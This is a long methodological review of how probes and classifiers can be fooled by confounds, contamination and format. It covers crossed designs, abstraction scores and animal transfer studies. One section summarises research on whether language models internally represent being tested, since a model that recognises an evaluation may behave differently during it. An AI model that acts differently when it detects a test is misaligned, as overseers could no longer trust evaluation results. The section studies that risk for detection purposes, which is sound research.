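Confounds are especially useful to a subject that has to distinguish only two categories, because any consistent difference between them is enough. Jensen and Altschul (2015), in *Two perils of binary categorization*, call the result a tailor-made classifier. Success with new members of the same two categories does not rule this out, they note, because the problem arises in training. Their other peril is the lucky guess, which can raise an animal's score on a two-choice test far above the share of items it recognises.

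Jensen and Altschul demonstrated both dangers with a bag-of-features classifier, which they considered incapable of abstraction. This kind of classifier groups small local patterns into clusters and describes an image by how often each cluster occurs in it, ignoring how the patterns are arranged. They allowed theirs only 100 clusters, to represent a cognitive limit. They trained it on half of 9,665 images in 102 categories from the Caltech-101 collection and used the other half as new examples.

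To show the effect of narrow training, Jensen and Altschul trained the classifier on two of the ten largest categories, then three, and so on up to ten. One category consisted of assorted background pictures, which have no consistent features. With only two other categories to choose from, the classifier still labelled 90% of the backgrounds correctly, by elimination. Its accuracy on them fell steadily as the number of categories grew.

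To show the effect of guessing, they retrained the classifier on all 102 categories. In each trial, it had to match n new pictures to n categories, with one picture from each. Random matching gets them all right with probability 1/n!, which is 1/2 for two pictures and 1/120 for five. If the classifier put several pictures in the same category, the simulation kept one of them there, chosen at random, and distributed the others among the unused categories. Even on the ten categories it recognised worst, the classifier got 72% of the two-picture trials right, which would count as a high score in many published studies. With four or five pictures, most of its successes on these categories included a guess.

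Their remedy for guessing is to train more categories in parallel and make the subject identify several on each trial. For example, an animal could have to select pictures from n categories in a fixed order. Guessing matters less for networks, because a researcher can test a probe on thousands of pictures and compare its score with chance. An animal may also settle for the 50% of rewards it gets by guessing, a problem that doesn't arise with a probe.

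The tailor-made classifier is a more serious problem, since many probes learn a single yes-or-no distinction. Training on more categories makes it harder for one confound to separate them all, but each category may have its own confound. In the simulation, for example, accuracy on airplanes, leopards and one set of faces stayed above 85% as the number of categories grew, although the classifier only counted local patterns.

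### Probes that never saw the category

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a probe can do with features that merely accompany an object. For horses, for example, they trained an ordinary probe and ran it on pictures without horses until it had wrongly labelled 50 of them "horse". They then trained a second, "misaligned" probe to separate these 50 pictures from other pictures without horses. Although this probe was trained without any pictures of horses, it could still separate new pictures with horses from those without. Across the 148 objects, the misaligned probes averaged 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones.

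The researchers also compared the two probes' directions in the layer's space using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The two probes for the same object had an average similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", which appear in similar rooms. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a significant part of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations, meaning features that predict the object without being necessary for it.

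The comparison does not fully support this conclusion. The ordinary probe selected the false alarms, so a probe trained on them will tend to point in a similar direction to the ordinary probe, whatever features are involved. Some false alarms may also share real features with the object, as a cow shares four legs and a long body with a horse. The experiment shows that a probe trained without any examples of the category can reach 74%, but not which features are responsible.

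A more direct test replaced the background of each test picture with a random picture that did not contain the object. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, close to chance. Part of this fall may be due to the strangeness of the composite pictures, because probes trained to match the object's outline, which should depend less on the background, still scored at most 60.7% on them. But images of what the probes responded to suggest that they also used the surroundings. The probe for cars responded to roads and vegetation, and the probe for buildings often responded to the upper corners of the picture, possibly to detect sky.

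The probes had picked up the objects to some extent. When the researchers calculated the effect of shifting the network's activity in the "dog" direction, the scores for dog breeds rose about 70% of the time, against roughly 50% for most other classes. The direction seems to mix the category with its usual surroundings, and accuracy on ordinary held-out pictures cannot separate the two. Crossed designs separate them systematically by combining every category with every value of a feature.

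### Test examples from another source

Researchers can also weaken a confound by taking the test examples from a source where it may not hold. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, did this with 6,049 essays by language learners from nine collections (corpora) in seven languages. Each essay had a rating on the European scale of language proficiency, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2. The researchers trained five types of probe on seven language models to predict the rating. If the models represent proficiency in general, a probe trained on some corpora should also work on a corpus it wasn't trained on.

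They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ.

Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays at level i that the probe placed at level j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if its predictions were unrelated to the true levels. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The researchers also trained a baseline classifier on only three surface features: essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

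| | New essays from the training corpora | Essays from a corpus left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Surface features only | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Advantage of the probes | 0.141 | 0.043 |

On new essays from familiar corpora, the probes seem to have learned much more than essay length, but most of their advantage over length disappears on an unfamiliar corpus. Differences in the distribution of ratings between corpora may explain this. In the Italian corpus, 775 of the 806 essays are at level A2 or B1, while in one of the English corpora, 373 of the 488 are at B2 or above. A probe that recognises the language or the essay topic can therefore narrow down the level without judging how well the learner writes, and this shortcut works just as well on held-out essays from the same corpus.

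Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that probing is not a reliable way to find a language-general measure of proficiency. Their result is clear evidence that the held-out scores were misleading. The reason for the drop is less certain, because language, topic, type of task and rating method can all change between corpora. In one Portuguese corpus the rating is the level of the course the learner attended, while another corpus uses ratings from 37 judges who compared essays in pairs. Even a perfect measure of proficiency might agree less well with ratings made in a new way. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan also cite Chi and colleagues, whose probes reached about 0.67 on essay questions left out of training. All those essays came from similar groups of American students, so a new topic alone need not cause a large drop.

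### Examples the network has already seen

The tests so far use examples left out of the probe's training data, but a network trained on material from the internet may have been trained on those same examples. Its representation of a dog photograph could then reflect the caption that accompanied the photograph in training, and the probe would be detecting a memorized label.

Estimates of this overlap differ widely. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* found that large training collections contained leaked images from every visual benchmark it examined. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) reports only 15 overlapping images among 25,417 used for evaluation, or 0.06%, after its researchers inspected 1,195 suspicious pairs by eye. Overlap does not always raise scores. In *MindVLM* (2026), a study of image captioning from brain activity, a model had seen 232 of the 1,000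 test images during training, but it scored lower on those images than on the rest, possibly because they were harder to describe.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed training images similar to the test images to measure their effect. CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions, does unusually well on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of everyday objects and animals. Researchers designed this set to be unlike ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs. The version of CLIP in this study learned from LAION-400M, about 400 million captioned images from the web. LAION-400M contains near duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches, while ImageNet's training set contains near duplicates of only 0.04%.

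For each test image t, they found the most similar training image,

s(t) = max over training images x of sim(t, x),

where sim is the cosine similarity of the two images' representations in a CLIP network. CLIP classified 35% of the sketches correctly when even the closest training image was dissimilar, and up to 69% when the training set contained a duplicate. This difference does not show that the duplicates helped, because sketches of common objects in common styles may be both easier to classify and more likely to have close matches on the web.

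The researchers therefore took a 200-million-image version of the collection, to which they had added ImageNet, and removed the roughly 8.3 million images that resembled a test sketch more closely than anything in ImageNet did. They then retrained CLIP from scratch. Its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still well above the 14% or so they would have expected from a network trained on ImageNet alone with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. This suggests that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

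But removing close matches does not make sketches a new kind of picture for the network. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that the training set could still contain sketches of cats when the test image was a sketch of a dog. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that many drawings and other renditions remained in these reduced training sets, and concludes that nobody has yet fairly tested how CLIP generalises to new styles. Similarly, according to *LAION-C* (2025), blurred and noisy images are no longer out-of-distribution for networks trained on web images, because the web contains many of them.

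With text, a training example can be equivalent to a test question without sharing its wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such semantic duplicates in the public training data of the language model Olmo 3. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the rest, then had another language model judge the closest matches. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder set. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

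This helps explain why other audits find so little overlap. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that nine of twelve text benchmarks matched its training corpora on fewer than 0.3% of items. To remove contaminated items, its researchers looked for shared runs of 13 words or word fragments. A filter of this type caught only 6.09% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.10% of the MBPP duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found.

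Training on duplicates of some test items can also raise scores on the others. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66.0% to 86.2%, about as high as on the half with duplicates. Accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles hardly changed, so the researchers called the gain shallow generalisation. But Olmo 3 was near chance on these puzzles from the start, which makes them a weak comparison. With programming exercises, the gain did extend to a related benchmark, where accuracy rose from 55.3% to 67.0%.

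A researcher who removes every duplicate of the test items from the training data may still be testing the network on a kind of item it was trained on. To be sure that items are new, researchers can create them after training ends or search the training data if it is public. They can also test a related set of items on which the network scores well above chance.

### Success on one shifted test set and failure on another

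Even if the test examples are new to both the network and the probe, success in one unfamiliar setting may not extend to another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, examined this in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on 128 examples from one dataset and tested them on that dataset and seven others. After training on a dataset called SNLI, the largest model of each family scored as follows, with chance at 50%:

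| Test set | OPT, 30 billion weights | OLMo2, 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (new examples) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT performs at chance on PAWS, but a researcher who tested it only on MNLI would probably conclude that it had learned what it means for one sentence to follow from another. The choice of test set also determines which model looks better, since OPT is well ahead of OLMo2 on SciTail but well behind it on PAWS.

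Boglioni and colleagues then asked whether a model that improves on one unfamiliar set also tends to improve on another. Both scores may rise simply because the model is getting better at the original task, so they removed this common influence. At each checkpoint t during training, they used the score on the original dataset to predict the score on an unfamiliar set d, and kept the difference:

eₜ(d) = actual score on d − predicted score on d.

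The correlation between these differences for two sets shows whether the model does unexpectedly well on both at the same time. The correlation was positive for some pairs of sets and negative for others, and its sign for the same pair could differ between models. Larger models did not show a clearer pattern.

The study covers a single task and uses fine-tuned models, so the correlations may be different for probes on a fixed network. The models' original training data may also have included some of the test sets; preliminary checks were inconclusive. But the scores on MNLI and PAWS still show that "out-of-distribution" is too broad a description of a test. A new dataset removes some of the cues that predicted the answer in training and keeps others, so a model can pass if the cue it relies on remains.

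## Separating the category from a feature by crossing them

Unlike a test on a new dataset, a crossed design lets researchers choose which feature changes. They build a test set in which each value of that feature, such as colour, occurs equally often with each category. For two shapes and two colours, this takes four groups of pictures: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Colour does not predict shape in this set, so their effects can be separated.

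### Training on red, testing on blue

The network has already finished training, perhaps on red squares and blue circles alone. The researcher then takes four steps:

1. Show the network 1,000 new pictures from each group and record the activity of one layer.
2. Train a linear probe to separate the red squares from the red circles.
3. Apply this probe, with its weights and threshold unchanged, to the blue squares and blue circles.
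4. Repeat with the colours exchanged, and average the two accuracies.

Colour cannot help the probe in step 2, because all its training pictures are red. The probe may still have learned a pattern that marks squares only when they are red, so step 3 is necessary. The probe should do about as well on blue pictures as on new red ones if the layer codes shape the same way in both colours, and no better than guessing if its codes for red and blue shapes are unrelated.

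If the red-trained probe fails, a second probe can help explain why. The researcher trains it on some examples from each of the four groups and tests it on the rest. If it succeeds, shape is readable from the layer but has no code common to both colours. If it also fails, the researcher has found no single flat boundary that separates squares from circles in both colours.

In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) call the average accuracy in tests of this kind cross-condition generalisation performance. They developed the measure for recordings from 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to every image changed without warning, and later it changed back. Each set of correct responses is a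 context. In the trials they analysed, nothing on the screen showed which context applied, so the monkeys had to infer it from recent trials.

Four images in two contexts make eight conditions. The researchers trained a probe to identify the context from three conditions of each context, then tested it on the remaining two, one from each context. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to choose which two to leave out, and cross-condition generalisation is the average test result over all 16.

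Just after an image appeared, a probe trained on all eight conditions could read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition generalisation was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, just before the neurons responded to the image, the probe's accuracy was also about 90%, but cross-condition generalisation was about 80%. Only the cross-condition test distinguished the two cases. Learning can also change one measure without the other. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that monkeys' neurons distinguished shapes equally well before and after learning, while generalisation from one set of stimuli to another improved.

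Bernardi and colleagues also linked the measure to behaviour. On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition generalisation for context was 7 to 11 percentage points lower, depending on the brain area. Ordinary accuracy also fell, by 5 to 7 points, but these estimates were much noisier and the drop was not significant. The data therefore do not clearly show that mistakes affect one measure more than the other.

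The same researchers trained a small network to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were above 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four, such as 1, 3, 6 and 8 against 2, 4, 5 and 7. A probe on the last hidden layer could learn any of these divisions almost perfectly, but cross-condition generalisation was above chance only for the two that the network had learned to report, odd against even and small against large.

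Accuracy can rise well above 50% by chance, because two random directions in a layer with 100 units are rarely exactly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, and even a cosine of 0.1 can be enough if the groups are far apart. Testing on more pictures does not remove this effect. Bernardi and colleagues therefore compared their results with simulated data in which they moved each condition to a random place in the space.

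### The angle between two codes

Whether a probe transfers from red to blue depends largely on how the four groups lie in the layer's space. Two arrows describe this arrangement, each running from the average circle to the average square of one colour:

u_red = average red square − average red circle

u_blue = average blue square − average blue circle

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, define the abstraction score for shape as the cosine of the angle between them:

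α = (u_red · u_blue) / (|u_red| |u_blue|).

The score runs from 1, for arrows that point the same way, to −1, for arrows that point in opposite directions.

A worked case shows what lowers the score. Let y be +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let s be +1 for red and −1 for blue. Apart from a constant that does not affect the score, the average of each group is

z = a·y + b·s + c·y·s,

where a, b and c are vectors. The vector a is the part of the shape code that both colours share, b is the code for colour, and c is the part of the shape code that reverses when the colour changes. The four averages are

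red square: a + b + c

red circle: −a + b − c

blue square: a − b − c

blue circle: −a − b + c.

Subtracting circles from squares gives u_red = 2(a + c) and u_blue = 2(a − c). The colour code b cancels out, so a layer can represent colour strongly and still have a perfect score for shape. If a and c are perpendicular, both arrows have length 2√(|a|² + |c|²), and the score is

α = (|a|² − |c|²) / (|a|² + |c|²).

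For |a| = 1 and |c| = 0.5, this is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. When the lengths are equal, it is 0. The lengths are equal in the layer with one unit for each combination of colour and shape, where a probe trained on red pictures performed at chance on blue ones.

Yang and colleagues also derive how often a red-trained probe makes mistakes on blue pictures. Suppose the probe measures how far a picture lies along u_red. The average blue square lies |u_blue|/2 from the midpoint between the two blue averages, but only the part of this distance along u_red counts, which is α|u_blue|/2. The average blue circle lies equally far on the other side. If the scores of individual blue pictures follow a normal distribution around these averages, with standard deviation σ, then

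P(error) ≈ Φ(−α|u_blue| / 2σ),

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With |a| = 1, σ = 0.5 and all three vectors perpendicular, the accuracies are:

| Length of c | Abstraction score | Trained and tested on one colour | Trained on all four groups | Trained on red, tested on blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 98.7% | 97.7% | 91.0% |
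| 1 | 0 | 99.8% | 97.7% | 50.0% |
| 2 | −0.6 | over 99.9% | 97.7% | 0.4% |

As c grows, it pushes squares and circles further apart within each colour, so shape becomes easier to read there, but the transfer from red to blue gets worse. A probe trained on all four groups is unaffected, because it can read shape along a and ignore c.

In the last row, the red-trained probe labels almost every blue square a circle. An accuracy far below chance therefore shows that the two codes are related but reversed. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports this in people who pursued prey on a screen. A classifier learned to tell from neural activity whether a person's own position was on the left or right. When tested on the prey's position instead, it was correct 73% of the time for the prey the person chose, but 32% of the time for the prey they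 did not choose.

The error formula assumes that the researcher moves the probe's threshold to the midpoint of the blue pictures. Without this step, a probe can fail even when the score is 1. Suppose c is zero but b is not perpendicular to a, so that in the "square" direction red pictures average 1.5 above the overall mean and blue pictures 1.5 below it. The red-trained threshold is then at 1.5, while the average blue square is at 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the average blue circle at −2.5. The probe classifies nearly every blue picture as a circle and scores 50%. After re-centring it scores 97.7%. If the blue pictures are half squares and half circles, their midpoint is the average of all of them, so re-centring requires no labels. Reporting the accuracy with and without re-centring lets a researcher tell a shifted code from a rotated one.

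Bernardi and colleagues give other reasons why parallel arrows may not be enough. The blue groups may be closer together than the red ones, which makes |u_blue| smaller in the formula. Uneven scatter among the red pictures may also tilt the probe away from u_red.

A layer with a large c is not necessarily worse. If c is zero, no flat boundary can separate red squares and blue circles from the other two groups, so a later layer could not respond to that combination using a weighted sum alone. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) describes the general trade-off. Random patterns of activity allow a linear readout to produce many different groupings but generalise poorly, while patterns that keep only one variable generalise well but allow few other groupings. The second row of the table falls between these extremes. A probe that reads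 along c could identify the combination with 84% accuracy, while the shape probe still transfers at 91%.

### How training changes the score

Yang and colleagues also ask when a network develops a high abstraction score. They begin with a network that has one hidden layer and no non-linear function, which is simple enough to solve exactly. Let ν stand for |c|²/|a|², with νₓ for the inputs and ν_y for the targets, meaning the outputs that training aims for. After long training, the hidden layer's score is

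α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

If the targets encode shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and the score reaches 1, no matter how much the way the pixels encode shape depends on colour.

When the targets have a higher score than the inputs, adding layers raises the final score. For inputs with a score of 0 and targets with a score of 0.9, their formula for deeper networks gives 0.63 with one hidden layer and 0.84 with five. If the initial weights are very small, the score can stay close to 1 for a long time and then fall to a lower final value, so the result of a transfer test may depend on when training stopped.

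Good targets provide a weaker guarantee when a network uses non-linear functions. With ReLU, a common function that replaces negative sums with zero, separate targets lead to a score of 1 only if νₓ is at most 1. This result holds for very wide networks under further symmetry assumptions. In experiments with small convolutional networks and pictures of coloured three-dimensional shapes, the final score was higher in deeper networks, and the maximum score was lower when the initial weights were larger. The simpler theory predicts both effects.

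All these results assume that the network trains on equal numbers of all four groups, so they do not predict what happens in a network trained only on red squares and blue circles.

A further theorem states that ReLU and one other non-linear function cannot raise a positive abstraction score and generally lower it. Yang and colleagues tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model from Google. They used 18 bilingual concepts, such as the difference between English and Spanish, each with 80 word pairs like "man" and "hombre". Here the language is the category and the word's meaning is the feature that varies. They removed the non-linear function from the block just before the layer they measured. The abstraction score rose for all 18 concepts, and probe transfer improved or stayed the same for 17, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

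This result agrees with the predicted direction, although Gemma uses GELU, a non-linear function that the proof does not cover. The result also does not test whether the error formula is accurate for a language model, though the formula closely matched the measured error in a ReLU network trained on artificial data.

### Shape against texture

Researchers can also cross features to test which of two conflicting cues has more influence on a network's answer. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues created images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the shape of a boat with the texture of a chair. They used neural style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of a second. People tended to name the shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tended to name the texture. Many researchers concluded that these networks have a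 built-in texture bias.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the experiment. The "texture" also contained colours and pieces of outline from the second object. It covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it for the network to detect. The people answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

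Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one feature at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid disrupted local shape, such as the outlines of parts. A smoothing filter that preserves edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people saw the same pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose from a list of written category names. The percentages below are shares of the accuracy on the original photographs:

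| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The network with basic training lost far more accuracy from the 6 × 6 shuffle than from the texture filter, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it depends mainly on local shape, not texture. This dependence is not a fixed property of this type of network, because the same architecture with modern training was much less sensitive, and CLIP came closest to people. It also matters what the network learns to classify, since ResNet50 relied more on colour when they trained it on medical images and more on texture when they trained it on aerial and satellite images.

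Part of the disagreement with Geirhos and colleagues is about how to distinguish texture from shape. A short piece of outline counts as texture if style transfer copies it from the second object, but as local shape if shuffling destroys it. A network that recognises objects by such pieces would therefore appear to favour texture in the style-transfer experiment and shape in the shuffling experiment.

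The two designs also measure different things. Suppose a network adds up the evidence for each object and names the one with the most, provided it has at least 1 unit. In an ordinary photograph, the texture provides 3 units and the shape provides 2. When the two indicate different objects, the network names the one that matches the texture. But if a researcher removes the texture, the shape still provides enough evidence and accuracy does not fall. The same network would show a texture bias in the first experiment and no reliance on texture in the second.

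The comparison between features in the second experiment is also uneven. In the researchers' own check, the filter left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape, so shuffling may have done more damage partly because it was a stronger change. Shuffling also creates straight edges between the pieces that never occur in photographs. When Burgert and colleagues weakened two features at once, accuracy was highest with only shape left intact, lower with only texture, and close to zero with only colour. This result supports their conclusion about shape, but it comes from the same imperfect methods.

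Both experiments measure the network's answers, but a network that answers "chair" to a boat-shaped picture may still represent the boat's shape in a hidden layer. A probe trained on pictures with one texture and tested on pictures with another could detect that shape.

### Does a language model represent that a prompt is a test?

Safety researchers want to know whether language models can tell tests from ordinary use, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for this distinction inside Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They built their preferred probe from 203 yes-or-no questions about whether the model was being tested. The probe's direction is the difference between the model's average activity for the two kinds of answer.

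Nguyen and colleagues then tested the probe on prompts from evaluations and from ordinary use. It reached an AUROC of 0.816, meaning that the test prompt scored higher than the ordinary one in 81.6% of pairs. Herrnstein and colleagues used the same statistic for their pigeons. As controls, Nguyen and colleagues tried a random direction (0.517), the length of the prompt (0.584) and the number of special characters (0.598). They concluded that the probe had found meaningful features of evaluation awareness and not just spurious correlations. The probe also labelled 100%, 94%, 81% and 37% of the prompts in four sets of deception tests as test-like, so they suggested that such tests look artificial to the model.

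The controls show that neither length nor special characters alone can explain the score, but they do not rule out layout. Benchmark questions often follow a rigid template, such as one with four lettered options, while people usually write to a chatbot in free form. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that prompts labelled as tests tended to be more structured, and that the probe mislabelled some ordinary prompts that resembled benchmark mathematics problems.

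Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated context from format with four groups of prompts:

- **Structured tests** are questions from three standard benchmarks.
- **Casual tests** are the opening turns from a benchmark of conversations.
- **Casual use** consists of prompts that people sent to a chatbot, taken from a collection called ShareGPT.
- **Structured use** consists of prompts from the same collection, which another language model rewrote as multiple-choice questions or word problems.

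She first trained probes on structured tests and casual use, the two groups that such studies normally compare, after matching the lengths of the prompts. She then trained other probes on all four groups. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the figures below, from one of its later layers, show how many prompts in each group the probe labelled as tests:

| Training data | Structured tests | Casual tests | Casual use | Structured use |
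|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured tests and casual use | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe follows format almost perfectly, much as a network trained on red squares and blue circles can follow colour. Results were similar in every layer Devbunova examined. When she had ordinary prompts rewritten in an academic tone without changing their layout, the probe labelled almost none of them as tests, so it was responding to the template rather than to formal language.

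These results do not show that the model lacks a representation of being tested, and Devbunova does not claim that they do. Context and format were aliased in the first probe's training data, so training did not favor context over format, even if the layer represented both. The second probe shows that information separating test prompts from ordinary ones can be read out across all four groups. But it was trained on all four, so it could succeed without a common code, as in the row of the worked case where the abstraction score was 0. A cross-condition test would train a probe on the two structured groups and apply it to the two casual ones.

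The experiment is also not a direct retest of the earlier claim. Nguyen and colleagues used a larger model and trained their preferred probe on questions that had the same layout whichever answer followed, so format could not distinguish the two sides in the training data. But the test prompts and ordinary prompts they used to check the probe also differed in format, so its AUROC of 0.816 could come from a direction that responds partly or entirely to format.

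### Features that stay uncrossed

A crossed design controls for only the features that the researcher crossed with the category. Devbunova crossed context with format, but not with the source of the prompts. All her ordinary prompts come from ShareGPT, and all her test prompts come from benchmarks. The second probe may therefore have learned which topics and phrases are typical of ShareGPT, which could produce the same score. A researcher could check this by testing the probe on ordinary prompts from another collection, such as WildChat, which Nguyen and colleagues used.

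Squares and circles raise the same problem, because area and corners are correlated with shape in both colours. The researcher can cross size as well, which doubles the number of groups to eight. Two categories and k features with two values each require 2^(k+1) groups. Ten features would require 2,048 groups, or more than two million pictures at 1,000 per group.

Some combinations of real-world features are rare or do not exist, so researchers have to manufacture them, which can introduce new features. For example, the model that rewrote Devbunova's prompts filled in answers to some of them. With those answers present, the probe trained on structured tests and casual use labelled 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. After she removed them, the figure rose to about 95%, so the answers had partly hidden the effect of format.

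## Features the network never met in training

If a network is trained on red squares and blue circles, a crossed design tests it only on new combinations of familiar colours and shapes. Researchers can also test a network on a feature that was absent from training. This is called transfer to a novel dimension, and it covers two very different situations.

If every training shape lies in the left half of a black background and every test shape lies in the right half, a network may fail the test only because training never adjusted the weights leading out of the input units for the right half. A black pixel has the value 0, so those units were inactive throughout training. Testing a new size can avoid this problem. If the training shapes are 20 pixels wide and appear all over the background, every input unit is active at some point in training, so a failure on shapes 40 pixels wide shows that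 what the network learned depends on size.

### Pigeons and new stimulus values

Qadri, Ashby and colleagues (2019), in *Testing analogical rule transfer in pigeons (Columba livia)*, used new values of familiar properties. They showed eight pigeons discs filled with parallel bars, which varied in width and tilt, and the birds pecked one of two coloured keys to choose a category. For four birds, the category depended on one property alone, such as tilt. For the other four it depended on both, and neither was enough by itself. With each property on a scale from 0 to 100, the average discs had roughly these values (some birds had the layout rotated):

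| Task | Category A in training | Category B in training | Category A in the test | Category B in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One property | 36 and 23 | 64 and 23 | 36 and 78 | 64 and 78 |
| Both properties | 21 and 40 | 40 and 21 | 60 and 79 | 79 and 60 |

In the one-property task, only the irrelevant property takes new values in the test. In the other task, both properties take new values, but the second property's value is still higher than the first's for discs in category A. Every answer on a test trial earned food, so the birds could not learn the right answers during the test.

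One bird never learned the one-property task. The other three scored 64%, 64% and 81% on the new discs, where chance is 50%. The four birds in the two-property task scored between 32% and 47%. None of them transferred, and the lowest score was reliably below chance.

People show a similar contrast, and psychologists had taken people's success on the one-property task as a sign that they extend a rule to new cases. Qadri and colleagues found that simple associations could explain the pigeons' results. In one of their models, each property has its own row of units. Each unit responds most to one value and less to neighbouring values, and training links the active units to a response. In the one-property task, new discs activate the same units for the relevant property as old discs did, so the model answers correctly. In the two-property task, a new disc from category A has the values 60 and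 79. The 60 is closer to category B's training average of 40 than to category A's, and the 79 is far from both training averages, so the model favours B. This would produce scores below 50%, like those of the four birds.

Association models fit five of the seven pigeons best, and a model with a curved boundary between the categories fit the other two best. Seven birds are too few to settle which mechanism pigeons use, but the modeling shows that a learner can pass a test with new values without an abstract rule.

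The model also has units for every width and tilt before training begins. This assumption is reasonable for a pigeon, which has seen edges of all kinds before the experiment, but it does not hold for the networks in the best-known tests of rule learning.

### Copying numbers and recognising syllable patterns

The psychologist Gary Marcus designed two of those tests. In one, described in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998), a learner sees five-digit binary numbers and has to produce the same number as output. All the training numbers are even, so they end in 0. The learner then has to respond to 11111. The training examples fit both a rule of copying every number, which gives 11111, and a rule of copying even numbers but subtracting 1 from odd ones, which gives 11110. In informal testing, Marcus found that adults consistently answered 11111.

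A network for this task has five input units and five output units, one for each digit. The last input unit stays at 0 in training because every training number ends in 0. Marcus defines the training space as the set of all inputs that contain only feature values from the training examples. The number 10110 lies inside this space even if the network did not train on it, while 11111 lies outside because no training number had a 1 in the last place.

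The second task comes from *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues, 1999), in which infants heard two minutes of three-syllable sentences. Some heard the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga", and others heard ABB, as in "ga ti ti". The researchers then played 12 sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Of the 16 infants, 15 preferred the sentences with the pattern they had not heard before. Familiar syllables could not explain this preference, so the infants seem to have recognised the pattern itself.

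Marcus and colleagues also trained a simple recurrent network, which feeds its hidden activity back into itself at each time step, to predict the next syllable. They used a one-hot code, in which each syllable has its own unit, set to 1 when the syllable occurs and 0 otherwise. The network learned the training sentences but did not extend the pattern to new syllables, whose units had stayed at 0 throughout training.

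### Why the weights of a silent input never change

A small network without hidden units shows the reason most clearly. Output unit j adds up the five inputs,

yⱼ = wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + wⱼ₅x₅ + bⱼ,

and training reduces the squared difference between each output and its target tⱼ,

E = ½ Σ (yⱼ − tⱼ)².

Training changes each weight in proportion to the gradient, which is the rate at which E changes with that weight:

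∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = (yⱼ − tⱼ) × xᵢ.

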